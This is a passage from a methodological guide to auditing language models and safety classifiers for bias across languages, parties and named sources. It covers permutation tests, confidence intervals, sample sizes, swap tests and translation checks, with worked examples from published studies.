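Some of the measured gap between the best and worst languages is due to chance. Halving that part takes four times as many texts per language. Testing more languages increases it, because there are more chances of an unusually good or bad result. An audit of twenty languages will therefore tend to find a bigger gap than an audit of five, even if both test the same model with the same number of texts per language.

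The general result comes from Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They showed that the usual measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups all come out too high, especially when some groups are small. For the variance, they could calculate by how much:

*expected observed variance* = *true variance* + *average sampling variance*

The sampling variance of a language's measured error rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of test texts. With an error rate of 10% and 100 texts, that is 0.0009, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the measured error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between languages, their variance is 0.0025. Subtracting 0.0009 leaves 0.0016, so the true standard deviation is about 4 points. This measure uses every language rather than just the two extremes, but it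 does not show the error rate for the worst-served speakers, so an audit should report that too.

### Testing whether a gap is real

A permutation test shows how large a gap chance alone would produce in a particular audit. To test a gap in miss rates, the auditor:

1. takes all the hateful texts, notes for each one whether the model caught or missed it, and calculates the gap between the highest and lowest miss rates;
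2. shuffles these results and deals them out again at random, giving each language as many as it had before;
3. calculates the gap in the shuffled data, where any difference between languages is due to luck;
4. repeats the shuffle several thousand times and averages the gaps, which gives the gap to expect if the model served every language equally;
5. counts how often a shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. If this happened in 150 of 5,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.03.

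Since sentences from the same template are not independent, Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates, and got these results:

| | Observed gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful sentences missed** | | | |
| Toxicity classifier | 35.7 | 23.3 | 0.03 |
| Large Qwen3Guard | 68.6 | 23.5 | below 0.001 |
| PolyGuard | 39.3 | 12.7 | below 0.001 |
| **Harmless sentences flagged** | | | |
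| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | below 0.001 |
| Large Qwen3Guard | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |

The large Qwen3Guard model's false-positive rates ranged from 19.9% in Hindi to 31.1% in Polish, a gap no larger than chance would produce, so they do not show a real advantage for Hindi. The gap in missed hate is far too large to be chance. Even without Hindi, it was 54.9 points, between Arabic and English, compared with 20.1 expected by chance. The evidence for a gap in the classifier's misses is weaker, because the researchers ran more than ten such tests and a p-value of 0.03 could easily turn up among them.

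Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting how far the observed gap exceeds the one expected by chance. For the large Qwen3Guard model, this excess is about 45 points. It is a sign that the gap is real, but it probably understates the gap's true size. Chance inflates a gap most when the languages' scores are close together, because it then determines which languages score best and worst. It has much less effect on the rank of a language that is far behind the others.

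An auditor using a permutation test to compare error rates between languages should not shuffle hateful and harmless texts together. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a classifier that missed 10% of the positive cases in each of two groups. In one group 80% of the cases were positive, and in the other 20%. A test that shuffled all the cases together raised a false alarm 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The auditor can avoid this problem by shuffling only the hateful texts when comparing miss rates and only the harmless texts when comparing false positive rates.

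AUC needs both texts that merit the label and texts that don't, so the auditor must use another remedy and divide each difference in AUC, real or shuffled, by its estimated standard error. In DiCiccio and colleagues' simulation with miss rates, this lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%.

### Margins of error

The bootstrap does not give a reliable margin of error for a best-minus-worst gap, although it works for many other statistics and many researchers would use it here. It draws a new sample of the same size from each language's own results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Because a best-minus-worst gap cannot be negative, the interval will almost never include zero, even if the model serves every language equally. Each draw also adds new sampling noise to the noise already in the data, which pushes the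 gaps up further.

In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten languages, the interval never included the true gap when that gap was zero. When the gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64–76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

Lum and colleagues corrected the bootstrap for the variance. A redrawn error rate has a sampling variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*², almost twice that of the original, so they subtract this larger amount from each draw. In simulations with 100 groups that really differed, the ordinary bootstrap interval included the true variance 10–15% of the time, and the corrected interval included it 93–95% of the time.

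Each language's own error rate also needs an interval. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives absurd results for small samples. If a model makes no errors on 50 texts, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor could be certain that it never makes any. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 test items, intervals of this kind that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate:

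(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a model makes no errors in 50 texts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its error rate runs from 0% to about 7%. If it makes 10 errors in 100 texts, the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%.

The Wilson interval assumes that the texts are independent, so it is too narrow for sentences that share templates. It also doesn't correct for singling out a language because it had the highest error rate in the audit. That rate probably reflects chance as well as poor labelling, so it would tend to be lower in a second test. The auditor should test the language again on new texts before naming it the worst served.

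### How many texts an audit needs

Sabadin and colleagues calculated how many texts it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model makes more errors in one language than in the others. If the error rate is 10% in the other languages, detecting a rate of 20% takes about 200 texts per language, and detecting 15% takes about 800. These numbers are roughly the same for 5, 10 or 20 languages. They are higher when errors are more common. If the usual rate is 30%, detecting a 10-point difference takes nearly twice as many texts as when it is 10%.

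An auditor measures misses on hateful texts and false positives on harmless ones. To detect 10-point differences between languages in both error rates, the auditor needs 200 texts of each kind per language, or 4,000 for ten languages. Detecting 5-point differences takes 16,000. If the texts are random posts, coders would have to read nearly 29,000 per language to find 200 hateful ones at the average rate in *HateDay*.

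Test suites make hateful texts easy to produce, but sentences from the same template add less information than independent sentences would. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 hateful sentences per language from only about 20 templates. The gap expected by chance was 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent sentences, so the 140 sentences provided only as much information as about 50 independent ones. Adding templates would have helped far more than adding sentences from the same templates.

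An auditor can need fewer queries to the model by choosing which texts to test. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repeatedly picks the texts likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In a test on English comments, it needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the difference in AUC between two groups to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. This test favoured the method because the researchers had deliberately built a large bias into the classifier. On a different task, with a commercial model that had a smaller gap, the method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for ordinary sampling.

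The method would save less in an audit across languages because it chooses from texts that already have human labels, and native speakers' time to label them usually costs more than queries. It also relies on a small helper model to predict how the audited model will score each text, which may work poorly in the languages where the auditor most needs it.

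## Testing political labels for sensitivity to names and parties

A model can label several languages about equally well and still treat the parties within each country differently. Some of the best results for political labelling across languages come from *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, which Victor Hartman and Petter Törnberg revised in July 2026. They compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with native-speaking coders in ten European languages. GPT-4o mini then labelled 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 19 countries for $156.

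GPT-4o labelled 1,186 tweets from the 2018 US Senate elections for negative campaigning. It agreed with the human labels (alpha 0.86) more closely than human coders had agreed with one another (0.79). The prompt contained only the codebook, which defined negative campaigning as an explicit attack on an opponent, or criticism of an opponent. Adding instructions lowered the alpha to 0.73.

The European test used parties' Facebook posts from the 2014 and 2019 European Parliament campaigns, a stricter definition, and labels from one coder per country. The table gives GPT-4o mini's results. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for negative posts and for all other posts, weighted by the number of posts in each group. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

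| Country | Posts | Negative posts, according to the coder | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Share of negative posts the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,373 | 46 | 96.9% | 0.968 | 49% |
| Austria | 823 | 81 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 41% |
| Italy | 2,276 | 267 | 90.7% | 0.894 | 37% |
| Britain | 2,043 | 65 | 96.3% | 0.962 | 37% |
| Poland | 1,315 | 128 | 91.7% | 0.901 | 28% |
| France | 1,508 | 35 | 97.6% | 0.973 | 27% |
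| Sweden | 1,031 | 43 | 96.6% | 0.958 | 26% |
| Hungary | 1,339 | 148 | 88.6% | 0.867 | 22% |
| Croatia | 1,069 | 29 | 96.4% | 0.960 | 14% |
| Netherlands | 385 | 19 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 11% |
| Spain | 2,394 | 98 | 95.6% | 0.944 | 10% |
| Ireland | 508 | 2 | 99.0% | 0.992 | 1 of 2 posts |

Hartman and Törnberg describe the model's performance as consistent across languages except Hungarian. The accuracy figures support this, but mainly because negative posts are rare. In Spain, a program that labelled no post negative would have been right 95.9% of the time, slightly more often than the model. The model labelled about 3% of the German posts negative and 1% of the Spanish ones, whereas the coders found slightly more negative posts in Spain (4.1%) than in Germany (3.4%). Some of this mismatch may come from having only one coder per country. People also found the task hard. When 13 coders labelled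 the same 150 British posts, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.46.

For the 18 million tweets, the researchers went back to the broader definition, which they had tested only on the American tweets. Six of the 16 languages had no human labels, so they also analysed the other ten separately. In both analyses, governing parties were less negative than opposition parties, and radical-right parties were the most negative. In the ten languages with human labels, the estimated share of negative tweets was 37% for the radical right and 28% for the radical left.

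That difference may be entirely real, but part of it would come from the model if the model labelled the same words as more hostile whenever a tweet seemed to come from the radical right. Agreement scores for whole countries cannot rule this out.

### How a swap test works

A swap test checks whether a model's labels depend on the names and parties in a statement. The auditor changes only the party, politician or source named and gives each version to the model in a separate chat. For example, an auditor could present 100 statements about immigration, once as Party A's and once as Party B's, and ask whether each is hostile to immigrants.

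| | Hostile as Party B's | Not hostile as Party B's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile as Party A's | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Not hostile as Party A's | 4 | 52 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Switching the party name changed 18 labels. In 14 cases only Party A's version was labelled hostile, and in four only Party B's, so the model labelled the same words hostile 10 percentage points more often when they named Party A. If neither name made the model harsher, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Comparing the labels in pairs makes the test more sensitive. If the test had used 100 different statements for each party, a difference between 44 and 34 hostile labels would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

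An auditor should report both the share of labels that changed (18%) and the net shift (10 points). If half the changes had favoured each party, the model would have favoured neither overall, but its labels would still have been unstable. Running each version several times shows how much of that instability occurs even when the names stay the same.

The statement also has to make sense with every name. A sentence about "US President Donald Trump" becomes false if the auditor replaces "Donald Trump" with "Angela Merkel", and the error may affect the model's label.

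Swap tests miss errors that come from the way a party writes. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models could predict the wording of political texts in 37 languages. The models predicted texts by far-right and nationalist parties less well than those by social democrats. The study did not test labelling, but if models also label such texts less accurately, changing the party's name would not reveal it. An auditor therefore also needs to compare error rates on each party's real texts.

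### Party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run with ten human coders in 2018. The experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each in five versions. One version named no party ("We stand for…"), and the other four each began with a different party, which was the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ. The coders saw one randomly chosen version of each statement and judged whether it was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Two GPT and two Llama models labelled all five versions of every statement.

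People judged statements more positively when the Greens' name was attached and more negatively when the FPÖ's was, but the two centrist parties' names had no clear effect. All four parties' names affected the models' labels. Compared with the same statements with no party named, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely and the SPÖ's made it 6.7 points more likely. The FPÖ's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely.

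The two GPT models called FPÖ statements negative 25 to 27 points more often than people did. This gap overstates the effect of the party's name, because the models were also more negative than people when no party was named. GPT-4o's neutral labels give clearer evidence of a one-sided effect. When the SPÖ's name was added to statements it had called neutral, GPT-4o relabelled 18% as positive and none as negative, whereas human labels changed about equally often in both directions.

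An average over all parties would hide much of the difference between them. GPT-4o's overall alpha with the human coders was 0.55, but it was 0.68 for statements with the SPÖ's name and 0.37 for those with the FPÖ's. The Llama models' labels were also affected by the names, but their agreement with the human coders was about the same for every party, partly because the coders saw the same names and reacted in the same direction. Auditors should therefore collect human labels without the names to test whether a name shifts the model's label away from what the text supports.

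Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, but the effect largely disappeared when Vallejo Vera and Driggers used 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases on less divisive subjects. The labels for these statements did not differ systematically between parties. Naming any party made GPT-3.5's labels more negative and GPT-4o's less negative. An auditor who compared only the FPÖ version with the version without a party, rather than comparing parties with one another, could have mistaken this general shift for a bias against the FPÖ.

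The experiment covers four older models, one country and one language, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size elsewhere. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a related test in which researchers changed the sponsoring party on real motions, including some from the Dutch parliament, and had models vote on them. Shifts in a party's favour were mostly small to moderate and varied greatly between models and parliaments. Voting also differs from labelling, because a model can reasonably consider a motion's sponsor when voting, even if it should ignore the sponsor when summarising what the motion says.

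### Politicians, countries and companies

Swapping politicians' names allows a much larger test than swapping the names of a few parties. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news reports. They translated the sentences into six languages and had seven models judge the sentiment towards the politician. One sentence read "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which should get the same label whoever X is.

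The researchers used entropy to measure how much a sentence's label varied with the name in it. Entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. If 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", it is about 0.47 bits. Each model's inconsistency score in a language is its average entropy over the 450 sentences. All 42 combinations of model and language had some inconsistency. On average, the models gave more positive labels to left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians and more negative labels to those on the right and far right. This bias was stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

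To check whether politics was responsible, the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country. The labels became more consistent and the political tilt largely disappeared. However, invented women still got slightly more positive labels than invented men, and Russian and other non-Western names still got slightly lower scores. Part of what looks like political bias can therefore come from gender or nationality. This matters when comparing parties, because women made up a larger share of the left-wing politicians in the sample.

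A year later, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reported a larger audit, with about 1.9 billion data points. It tested 16 models on politicians, countries and companies in English, Russian and Chinese. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, and each sentence had to contain enough evidence to settle the label. For example, "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" calls for "conflict of interest" whoever X is. If the label changes with the name, the change is hard to defend as a reasonable inference.

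Synthetic sentences may not produce the same biases as real ones, so the researchers also used four existing datasets of news, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked claims. They replaced the names in these texts with the names they wanted to test and calculated a bias score for each name. They then had GPT-5.1 write comparable sentences and calculated the scores again. For two versions of a large Llama model, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. Names that scored higher in real sentences also tended to score higher in synthetic ones.

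These correlations are good evidence that synthetic sentences reveal which names a model favours, but weaker evidence that they reveal how strongly, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if the effects are twice as large in one set. GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details such as gender or place, which probably made them more like the synthetic ones.

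The scoring formula needs similar care:

*bias score* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

*s* is the expected value of the label the model gives a sentence with a particular name, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *s* across all the names. Suppose "positive" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "negative" as −1. If the model gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, then *s* is 0.6. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias score is 1. It is also 1 with a mean of 0.595 and a standard deviation of 0.005, even though the name then hardly affects the answer and would probably change no label. An auditor who wants to measure the effect on labels should count how many change when the name changes.

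On this scale, averaged over all the sentences and settings, centrist and left-wing politicians scored 0.04 and right-wing ones −0.05. Individual politicians varied much more, from −0.87 for Donald Trump to 0.55 for Jacinda Ardern. Western countries averaged 0.28 and those of the Global South −0.05. Scores also depended on the task. Israel scored above average on three tasks but −0.43 when the models had to detect breaches of international law, and far-right politicians scored slightly higher than others when the models judged leadership. A test of general sentiment can therefore miss the bias in the labels a project uses, or show the opposite bias.

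Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the average size of the bias but did not change its direction. All 16 models have openly available weights, so the audit provides no direct evidence about closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

Names may also affect labels for false claims. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) reports that models which rated a world leader more favourably also accepted more false claims that flattered that leader. The link was weaker for unflattering claims. Audits of fact-checking labels should therefore test flattering and unflattering claims separately, because an average over both could hide a model's tendency to accept flattering false claims about politicians it rates highly.

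In real news articles, a model may also judge the author by what the article says about each side. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, labelled the bias in about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.65 to 0.68 among the three annotators, but only 0.34 between their labels and those GPT-5 gave without guidelines. The models tested tended to rely on how positive or negative the words about one side were, and to confuse the views of people quoted with those of the author. Such a model could label a neutral report as biased against Israel because it quotes a verbal attack on Israel. A swap test that changes only who is speaking can reveal this error.

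### The stated nationality of an author

The source a text is attributed to can also affect how a model rates it. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*), Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 sensitive topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source and once with each of nine sources, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another language model, giving 192,000 ratings. Without a source, the models largely agreed with one another. All four gave lower ratings when the statements were attributed to a person from China, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

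In the preprint version, DeepSeek's agreement with statements fell by about 6 percentage points overall, and by 24 points on international politics, when they were attributed to a person from China instead of having no source. On international politics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its generated explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to follow Beijing's position.

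This explanation suggests that the model was partly judging whether such a person would make the statement, not only whether it was convincing. Grok 2 did something similar with a statement supporting universal public healthcare, giving it 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". A uniform dislike of Chinese authors therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people than with unattributed ones.

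The experiment is limited as a test of content labels in two ways. First, the models rated how much they agreed with each statement, and a model might disagree with a statement without calling it hateful or false. Second, the models had written the statements, and their average agreement was generally above 90% when no source was named, so naming a source could lower a rating far more than it could raise it. A test of content labels should include some statements that the model accepts, some that it rejects and some that it doubts when no source is named.

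Auditors can easily run such a test on their own material. A press release from the science news service idw about the study recommends asking the same question with and without the source. Auditors can also add a third version that attributes the text to "a person", which separates the effect of a nationality from the effect of mentioning any author.

### Softened opinions and harmful labels

Some errors affect every party's texts in the same way, so a swap test cannot find them. People in surveys often give the answer that seems most acceptable, which is called social-desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, for a similar tendency, using tweets that people had already labelled.

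All three models labelled too few tweets as against abortion and too many as neither for nor against. In the human labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets were against abortion, 16.4% were in favour and the rest were neither. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9%.

Such an error can distort the balance between two camps even if a model treats them identically. If a model moved 40% of each camp's tweets to "neither", the opponents' share would fall from 67.5% to 40.5% and the supporters' share from 16.4% to 9.8%. The opponents' lead would shrink from 51 points to 31. A researcher would conclude that opinion was much more evenly divided than it was, and a swap test would not detect the error.

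The models erred in opposite directions on harmful content. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60.4% of the others, and Qwen2.5 was similar. Mistral labelled 75% of these tweets as hateful, compared with 43% in the human labels.

Zephyr's estimate that 43% of 500 tweets were hateful was exactly right, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones. The same error rates would give a wrong total for a country or party with a different share of hateful posts. If only 10% of posts were hateful, for example, Zephyr's estimate would be about 28%. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that a model's labels are suitable for comparing groups.

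Changing the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 53.9% but lowered Qwen2.5's. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate to 37.1%. The study also does not establish the cause. The models differ both in their original training and in how their developers trained them to behave, so a tendency to give socially acceptable answers is only one possible explanation. Larger and newer models may behave differently, but an auditor can test them the same way, by measuring misses, false alarms and the use of neutral labels against a human-labelled sample.

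### When a party name is useful context

A label can change with the party and still be correct. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants". This probably means helping immigrants if it comes from a party that wants better support for refugees, and probably the opposite if it comes from one that campaigns for deportations. If the codebook defines the label by what the speaker wants, the party is legitimate evidence. Some concepts require that evidence, such as negative campaigning, which is an attack on an opponent, so a coder has to know which side the author is on.

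The party should not change the label if, under the codebook, labels are supposed to reflect only what the text says, or if the wording is enough to decide the label, as in the sentence about undisclosed business ties. To separate bias from the use of context, auditors can have several people label the statements without names, then sort the statements by whether those people agreed. If a name changes the model's labels on statements where people agreed, that is good evidence of bias. Changes on the other statements may be reasonable inferences if the codebook allows them.

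Even then, the inference can be wrong. Researchers can check it by asking people who have read the surrounding manifesto or speech to decide what the speaker meant. If adding the party's name brings the model's labels closer to these readers' judgments for every party, the name is useful. If adding the name improves the labels for the SPÖ but makes them worse for the FPÖ, the model is relying on a stereotype of the FPÖ, and the researcher should leave the name out.

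A study that compares parties has a stronger reason to hide their names. If a model labels a statement hostile partly because it comes from the FPÖ, the finding that the FPÖ is hostile is partly circular, and any regression that uses the labels has the same problem. The error would be largest when a party changes its position, because the model would keep labelling it by its reputation. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) similarly warns about models that learn to link an article's tone with its ideology, although on strongly partisan topics its human and model labels agreed on the direction of that link.

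Hiding names can make a sentence ambiguous, and a slogan or typical phrase may still reveal the party. A researcher can label the texts both with and without names and check whether the comparison between parties changes. If it does, people most need to read the texts whose labels changed.

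## Testing whether the language itself changes the label

An auditor can test whether language affects a label by giving a model the same content in two languages and comparing the results, much as a swap test does with party names. Comparing error rates on each country's own posts cannot isolate the effect of language, because those posts also differ in content. If a model labels Polish posts hostile more readily than English posts with the same meaning, a researcher using it to compare Polish and British politicians would find a difference that came partly from the model.

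### Separating the text from the instructions

Every labelling task has a text language, in which people wrote the post, and an instruction language, in which the user tells the model what to do. An auditor who changes both at once cannot tell which one changed the label, so the test needs all four combinations. In this invented example, a model labels 500 Polish posts and their English translations:

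| Share of posts labelled hostile | English instructions | Polish instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Polish posts | 31% | 32% |
| English translations | 25% | 26% |

Changing the text from English to Polish adds 6 percentage points and changing the instructions adds 1, so using the same instructions for every country would remove little of the difference. Researchers can choose the language of the instructions, but they usually can't choose the language of the posts.

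Label names can also change in strength when translated. The nearest Polish word for "hostile" may suggest something harsher than the English word, so it is safer to have the model answer with a code such as "1" or "0" in every language. The definition of each code still needs translating, and a native speaker should check it as carefully as they check the posts.

### Checking the translations

Translation can change a text's political stance as well as its toxicity. Lerner and Yvon warn that machine translation can reverse that stance and can be worse for some parties' texts than for others'.

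In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues and sorted their free-form answers by stance. For 18 of the issues they also used machine-translated questions in the local languages, and they concluded that models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. But one of their printed examples does not ask the same thing in both languages. The Ukrainian question asks which side is justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine, while the Russian one asks, roughly, which side "acted" in the conflict, and contains no word for "justified". Different answers to those two questions would be weak evidence that the language itself affects a model's stance.

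Native speakers can catch such errors by reading the two versions side by side. A stronger check is to have people relabel the translations without seeing the originals. If their labels change along with the model's, the translation is the more likely cause. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, discussed below, compares human labels for English and translated texts in this way.

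### Measuring how much labels change anyway

A model can label the same text differently from one run to the next, as Gilardi and colleagues found when they ran ChatGPT repeatedly. An auditor therefore needs to run each language version of a post several times, as in a swap test, and to paraphrase posts within one language to see how many labels change with wording alone.

Suppose that in the invented example, 60 of the 500 posts (12%) get a different label in Polish than in English, while paraphrasing the English versions changes only 25 labels (5%). Language then changes more labels than rewording does. Of the 60 changes, 45 are towards "hostile" in Polish and 15 are away from it. McNemar's test checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce:

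*χ²* = (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

If changes in both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000 tests. The shift is therefore towards hostile labels. It adds 30 of them, which is the 6-point difference in the table.

The auditor should also run the test on the paraphrases. If their 25 label changes split 13 to 12, the statistic is 0.04 and rewording has no clear direction. A split of 20 to 5 gives a statistic of 9, which suggests that wording alone can push labels one way, so part of the shift between languages might come from the translator's phrasing.

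McNemar's test cannot detect translation bias by itself. It accounts for chance in which posts the auditor picked, but not for a translator's habits. A translator who softened every insult would produce a highly significant result. A second translator working independently is the best protection.

### Studies that measured labels

*Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of instruction language on real labels. Six open models labelled whether a fact-checked claim was relevant to a social media post, for 16,000 pairs of posts and claims in 20 languages. The posts and claims stayed in their original languages, and only the language of the instructions changed. GPT-4.1 translated the instructions, and native or proficient speakers reviewed the translations.

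The table covers the 8,000 pairs in which the post and the claim were in the same language. It shows how many points the models gained or lost when the instructions switched from English to that language. The score is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant pairs.

| | Question only | With a task description | With a description and ten examples | With step-by-step reasoning |
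|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | −4.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | −9.2 | +3.2 | +0.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.6 | +10.9 | +0.8 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.6 | −7.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |

English instructions were clearly better on average only when the prompt was a bare question. Adding examples made the choice of language matter much less for most models. Gemma with a task description gained a lot when the instructions switched from English, but it started from a low score of 55.5. Qwen3 14B with step-by-step reasoning, the best combination in English at 85.2, lost almost 5 points after the switch. An auditor therefore has to test instruction language with the exact model and prompt that the project will use.

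These figures are F1 scores, so they do not show which way the labels moved. They are also averages over 20 languages, so small gains in some languages could offset a large loss in another.

Evidence on the effect of a text's language is more mixed. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) had Llama 3.2 rate how urgent emergencies were. The model labelled a gas leak "critical" in English and Indonesian, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. It classified at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages. An audit that drops unlabelled texts compares different texts in different languages, so it should report how many are missing in each language.

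GPT-4o and similar models may do better. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a multilingual collection of articles and their sources, compared model ratings of the sources with human ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated about as closely when the model read the original as when it read an English translation. This suggests that the language has little effect on how well the model ranks sources, but a correlation cannot show whether the ratings were higher overall in one language.

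*Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) uses a design that other auditors could easily copy. The researchers ran the same prompts on Luxembourgish news comments and on their English, French and German translations, after manually correcting mistranslated names of countries and languages. Because the prompts were the same, differences in the instructions cannot explain a change in labels. Remaining translation errors could, since the researchers corrected only certain kinds of mistake.

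### Forced judgements about war and leaders

In most research on language and politics, models give their own judgement instead of a label. In many of these studies, the model must choose a number or an option, which makes its answers easy to compare across languages. Like the agreement ratings that Germani and Spitale collected, these judgements are only indirect evidence about labelling.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) makes the widest comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Each pro-Russian statement (for example, that Russia invaded mainly because of security concerns) was paired with a pro-Ukrainian one (that Russia invaded mainly to dominate Ukraine). For each language, Chupilkin subtracted average agreement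 with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, which gives a balance between −100 and 100.

The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then matched countries with their official languages. Countries where the answers leaned less towards Ukraine tended to have a public with a more favourable view of Russia (correlation 0.57 across 35 countries) and a government that gave Ukraine less aid relative to the size of its economy (−0.71 across 41 donors).

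If a model agrees more readily with everything in some language, its agreement rises on both sides of each pair and the balance stays the same, but the pairs do not correct for poor comprehension. A model that understands Sango poorly may give middling scores to both sides, and because every balance is negative, anything that pulls scores towards the middle looks like a lean towards Russia. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the results for Russian and Mandarin, which models handle well. The translations also had only automatic checks, so the results for the smallest languages are the least secure.

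*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used only English and Mandarin, but native speakers reviewed the translations. Eight models answered 39 survey questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, and they rated authoritarian leaders significantly higher in Mandarin than in English. Because this could simply mean that the models were more generous to all leaders in Mandarin, the study scored democratic and authoritarian leaders separately. It reports that the models' general preference for democratic leaders weakened in Mandarin.

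The same models also rated 30 statements from the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people most need strict discipline and the will to fight for family and country rose from 2.67 out of 6 in English to 4.00 in Mandarin. This is weaker evidence than the leader ratings because agreement counts as authoritarian on every statement. A model that agrees more readily in Mandarin would therefore score as more authoritarian whatever the statements said.

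Script may matter as well as language. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared ratings in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, so Chinese, like Hindi, needs testing in both scripts.

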